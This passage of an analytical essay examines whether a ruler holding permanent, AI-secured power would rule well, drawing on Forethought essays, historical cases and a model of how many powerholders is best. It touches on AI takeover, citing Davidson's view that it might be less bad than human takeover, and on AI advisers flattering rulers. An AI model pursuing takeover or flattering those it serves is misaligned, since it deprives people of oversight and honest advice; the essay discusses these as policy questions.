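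Even with the best current surveillance, a ruler still depends on people. A camera may identify a protester, but officers still have to arrest her, and the officers who run the cameras may be plotting against the ruler. Today's autocracies therefore provide little evidence about a regime that could replace its officers with machines.

### The case for a perfectly secure ruler

If one person did gain permanent power with the help of AI, he might govern well. The argument for expecting this has four premises.

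1. Most people wish others more good than harm, even if they put themselves first.
2. Past rulers did most of their harm because they were afraid of losing power, wanted scarce wealth or had bad information.
3. Perfectly secure power, with a loyal and honest AI far more capable than any human, would remove all three causes.
4. People who are safe and well informed tend to become better over time, and they rarely commit themselves to never changing their minds.

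So even a fairly selfish ruler would probably become a good one after decades or centuries of thinking about what to do with his power.

Russian serfdom shows how scarcity can cause harm. Many nobles exploited their serfs for money rather than out of cruelty, and freeing them would have cost the nobles much of their income. In the late 1950s, a Soviet official in the Ryazan region promised to triple meat production. To meet the target, farms slaughtered so many animals that production later collapsed. An honest adviser who could predict the collapse might have prevented it.

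AI could also let a ruler be generous while giving up very little. If it increased the world's output a thousandfold, a ruler who kept 99% for himself would still leave everyone else with ten times what the world produces now.

The earlier example of the altruist who repressed his opponents to keep office also supports the optimistic view. If nothing could remove him, repression wouldn't make him any safer, so he would choose tolerance whenever it benefited the people at all.

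One optimistic estimate gives a 90–99% chance of a good outcome under a single ruler with secure power, and a 1–10% chance of a very bad one. The very bad outcomes include rule by a sadist who never changes, and even a 1% chance of that is a strong reason not to want a single ruler with secure power. Some optimists would also rather not build very powerful AI yet, but they think one ruler would be less dangerous than millions of people who could each use AI to invent new weapons.

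Their critics reply that other people's AI would also improve defences. They point out that spreading power has usually helped the people affected by it. India, for example, had repeated famines under British rule, but none on the same scale after independence. This comparison is only partly relevant, because Indian voters couldn't use their new power to build weapons that threatened the world. Who is right depends on whether defences would improve as quickly as attacks, which nobody knows.

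### Fear, scarcity and bad advice

*The totalitarian threat* conflicts with the claim that fear, scarcity and bad information caused most of the harm done by totalitarian regimes. Caplan says that only a small fraction of their brutality was necessary to keep power, and that its main purpose was to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. A ruler with that aim would have no reason to abandon it once he was safe, and AI would make it easier to achieve. Better information might prevent a famine, but it wouldn't stop him from hating a particular group.

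Fear also can't explain why many student leaders in the Swiss experiments took money at their followers' expense. But the money was useful to them, and a ruler who already had more than he could use would have less reason to take from others.

He might also have less reason to pay attention to them. Leopold II treated Belgians, whose support he needed, far better than people in the Congo, and a ruler with machines to do everything would not need anyone's support. The United States drove Native Americans off their land because it wanted the land and had little use for their labour. A ruler with the resources of many planets might not need anyone's land, but he might still prefer people who admired him, use new technology to create them, and give them what he would otherwise have given to everyone else.

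If several such rulers competed, scarcity would return. A ruler who spent heavily on ordinary people would have less to spend on weapons, so the least generous might win.

Good information would depend on the ruler's choice of adviser. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues for AI that pushes back when its user is about to do something wrong. It compares this to giving a president advisers of good character instead of cronies. But a ruler who could choose his own AI might not want one that disagreed with him. In 2026, the American government rejected limits that the AI company Anthropic wanted on military uses of its models. A government may have other reasons for rejecting a company's conditions, but the dispute suggests that powerful customers may not accept an AI that can refuse their requests.

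Optimists reply that a highly capable AI would flatter a ruler only if he asked it to, and that he would remember asking. That gives some protection against accidental self-deception, but it doesn't help if he prefers flattery or thinks his critics are dishonest.

An honest AI adviser could also lead him in many directions. One that kept pointing out contradictions between his statements might turn him into a careful philosopher. Another might truthfully tell him he would be happier as a devout Christian or Confucian. He would be following his own wishes in either case, but people would live under very different regimes, depending partly on how developers had trained his AI.

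### Would a secure ruler improve?

Safety gives people the freedom to reflect but doesn't make them do it. People often reconsider their lives when something has gone wrong, so a ruler with endless entertainment and no serious problems might never feel the need. Such a ruler could be like a three-year-old who has unlimited power and will grow up only if he asks to. He would have plenty of time to become wise but might never ask to grow up.

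A long life gives a ruler more time to begin thinking seriously about his values, as optimists hope, but also more time to do something irreversible first, such as telling his AI to make him permanently certain of his religion. If he has a 1% chance each year of beginning to reflect, he has about a 63% chance of doing so within a century. But if he also has a 2% chance each year of doing something irreversible, his chance of ever beginning to reflect is only about one in three.

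Reflection might not lead everyone to the same values either. Some optimists expect most people to end up wanting others to be free and happy while keeping a large share of resources for their own projects. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* finds the arguments for moral convergence from present agreement and past progress unconvincing. People with very different worldviews now value health, wealth and autonomy, but they may still disagree about what to do with a galaxy's resources once they are no longer poor or ill.

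A stronger version of the optimistic argument doesn't depend on the ruler improving. If he cares about other people even slightly, he can tell his AI to make their lives better and then forget about them. This could work if he leaves people free to say what they want. But if he has firm views about what is good for them, he may try to cure people of being gay or make everyone follow his religion, and sincerely think he is helping. Lee Kuan Yew and Nyerere both had such views, but neither could make them permanent.

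### Who would seize such power

Even if most people would use absolute power kindly, those who seize it might not. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that people who would take over the world are likely to score higher than average on the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. He also thinks AI is less likely than humans to be sadistic or vengeful, and he leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

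The effect of this selection depends on how much more willing malevolent people are than others to seize power. Suppose 1% of the people who could seize power are malevolent. If they are ten times as likely as the others to do so, about 9% of those who seize power will be malevolent. If they are 30 times as likely, about 23% will be. The first figure is within the optimists' range for very bad outcomes, but the second is far above it.

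Davidson also accepts part of the optimistic argument. People with dark-triad traits often harm others to get something they want, and a ruler who already controlled the world would have less reason to do so. Someone who had lied and killed to gain power might then behave better. The argument wouldn't apply to a ruler who enjoyed cruelty or wanted revenge.

The selection would be weaker if the ruler gained this power without planning to. An elected president might happen to be in office when his country's AI became decisive. He would still have won a contest for power, but without having to overthrow a government. A good person might also refuse to take over even if he could do it without bloodshed, leaving the chance to someone with fewer scruples.

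### One powerholder or many

Sharing control of the future among more people would make it less dependent on one person's character. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models this by asking how many powerholders would be best if each were as different from the others as two people chosen at random. In one version of the model, there are three types:

- *bodhisattvas*, named after the compassionate figures of Buddhism, want to use as much of the universe as possible for the best purposes;
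- *rivals* want just as many resources for purposes that conflict with these, such as filling space with copies of themselves;
- *easygoers* are satisfied with good lives in our own galaxy and care little about the rest of the universe.

After the easygoers have taken what they want, the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant resources equally among themselves. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the share of possible value that people achieve is

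*B* / (*R* + *B*).

With one bodhisattva and one rival, the share is 1/2. With one bodhisattva and no rivals, it is 1, even if there are thousands of easygoers. With no bodhisattvas, it is 0.

The table assumes that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The last column adds a fourth type, *destroyers*, at a rate of one in 100,000. A single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero, perhaps by setting off a disaster that nobody can stop.

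| Number of powerholders | Expected share without destroyers | Expected share with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | Almost 0% |

At first, adding a person mainly raises the chance that the group includes a bodhisattva. Once the group probably has one, adding more people brings little benefit and makes a destroyer more likely. According to the essay, one person is fairly unlikely to be able to destroy so much, because the others would probably foresee the danger and prevent it.

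A larger group can also fund things that each member values only a little. Suppose each powerholder values a dollar spent on a shared ideal one thousandth as much as a dollar spent on a private project. None of them would fund the ideal alone, but if more than 1,000 of them agree to give a dollar each, each values the total shared spending more than the dollar they gave up. In general, if *m* is the value of a dollar of shared spending relative to a dollar of private spending, the deal is worthwhile once the group has more than 1/*m* members.

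Powerholders could also criticise one another in ways that dependent advisers might not. Most of this benefit would probably come from having tens or hundreds of them instead of one. Overall, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and 1 million, but suspects it is higher because the model leaves out fairness and the way coups select for bad people.

These numbers depend on guesses that could easily be wrong. The essay's estimate of how common bodhisattvas are ranges from one in four people to one in a million. Members of a small group that seized power would also probably think alike, so 100 conspirators might add little more diversity than one.

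An easygoing single ruler might give everyone on Earth a long and comfortable life. The optimists would count that as a good outcome, but the model gives it almost no value because he leaves the rest of the universe unused. The 0.01% for a single ruler therefore doesn't mean that people would almost certainly be miserable, and anyone who cares mainly about how people will live can accept the model and still be fairly optimistic about such a ruler.

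### Which earlier findings would still apply

Many findings about ordinary rulers hold only if someone can remove the ruler. A ruler with an army of machines would have no winning coalition to pay, so he could spend everything as he liked, and governing well would not make him safer. He would also lose the selfish reason for good government that Olson described, because he could get what he wanted from machines instead of taxpayers. For the same reason, Forethought warns that even democracies could become autocratic once governments no longer need people as workers or soldiers.

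Some of the changes would be for the better. A ruler who couldn't fall would not need to block development, choose mediocre advisers for their loyalty or purge officials who might be plotting. His benevolence would matter more than any past ruler's, because little else would make him treat people well and little would stop him if he wanted to.

The findings about sincere mistakes would still apply. Nyerere took years to admit failure, and a ruler who needed neither popular support nor foreign donors could take much longer. An honest AI would help him notice his failures, but nobody could make him act on what he learned.

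The odds of lasting good rule would also change, because a ruler who never dies needs no successor. If he had a 90% chance of being good and staying good, people would have a 90% chance of permanent good rule and a 10% chance of permanent bad rule. With ordinary successions, they would probably live under both good and bad rulers, but they could recover from the bad ones.

One way to keep recovery possible is to give important decisions an expiry date. Forethought suggests this for new laws and institutions, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. The founders of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, began with temporary agreements and negotiated permanent ones later, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project.

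An expiry date constrains a ruler only if someone else can refuse to renew his power. Forethought therefore proposes that several companies supply a country's military AI and that several branches of government oversee it. Other countries could also keep control of equipment that AI developers need, such as the machines that make advanced chips. A benevolent ruler could support such limits, but he would have to do so before he became impossible to remove, because after that they would last only as long as he chose to obey them.
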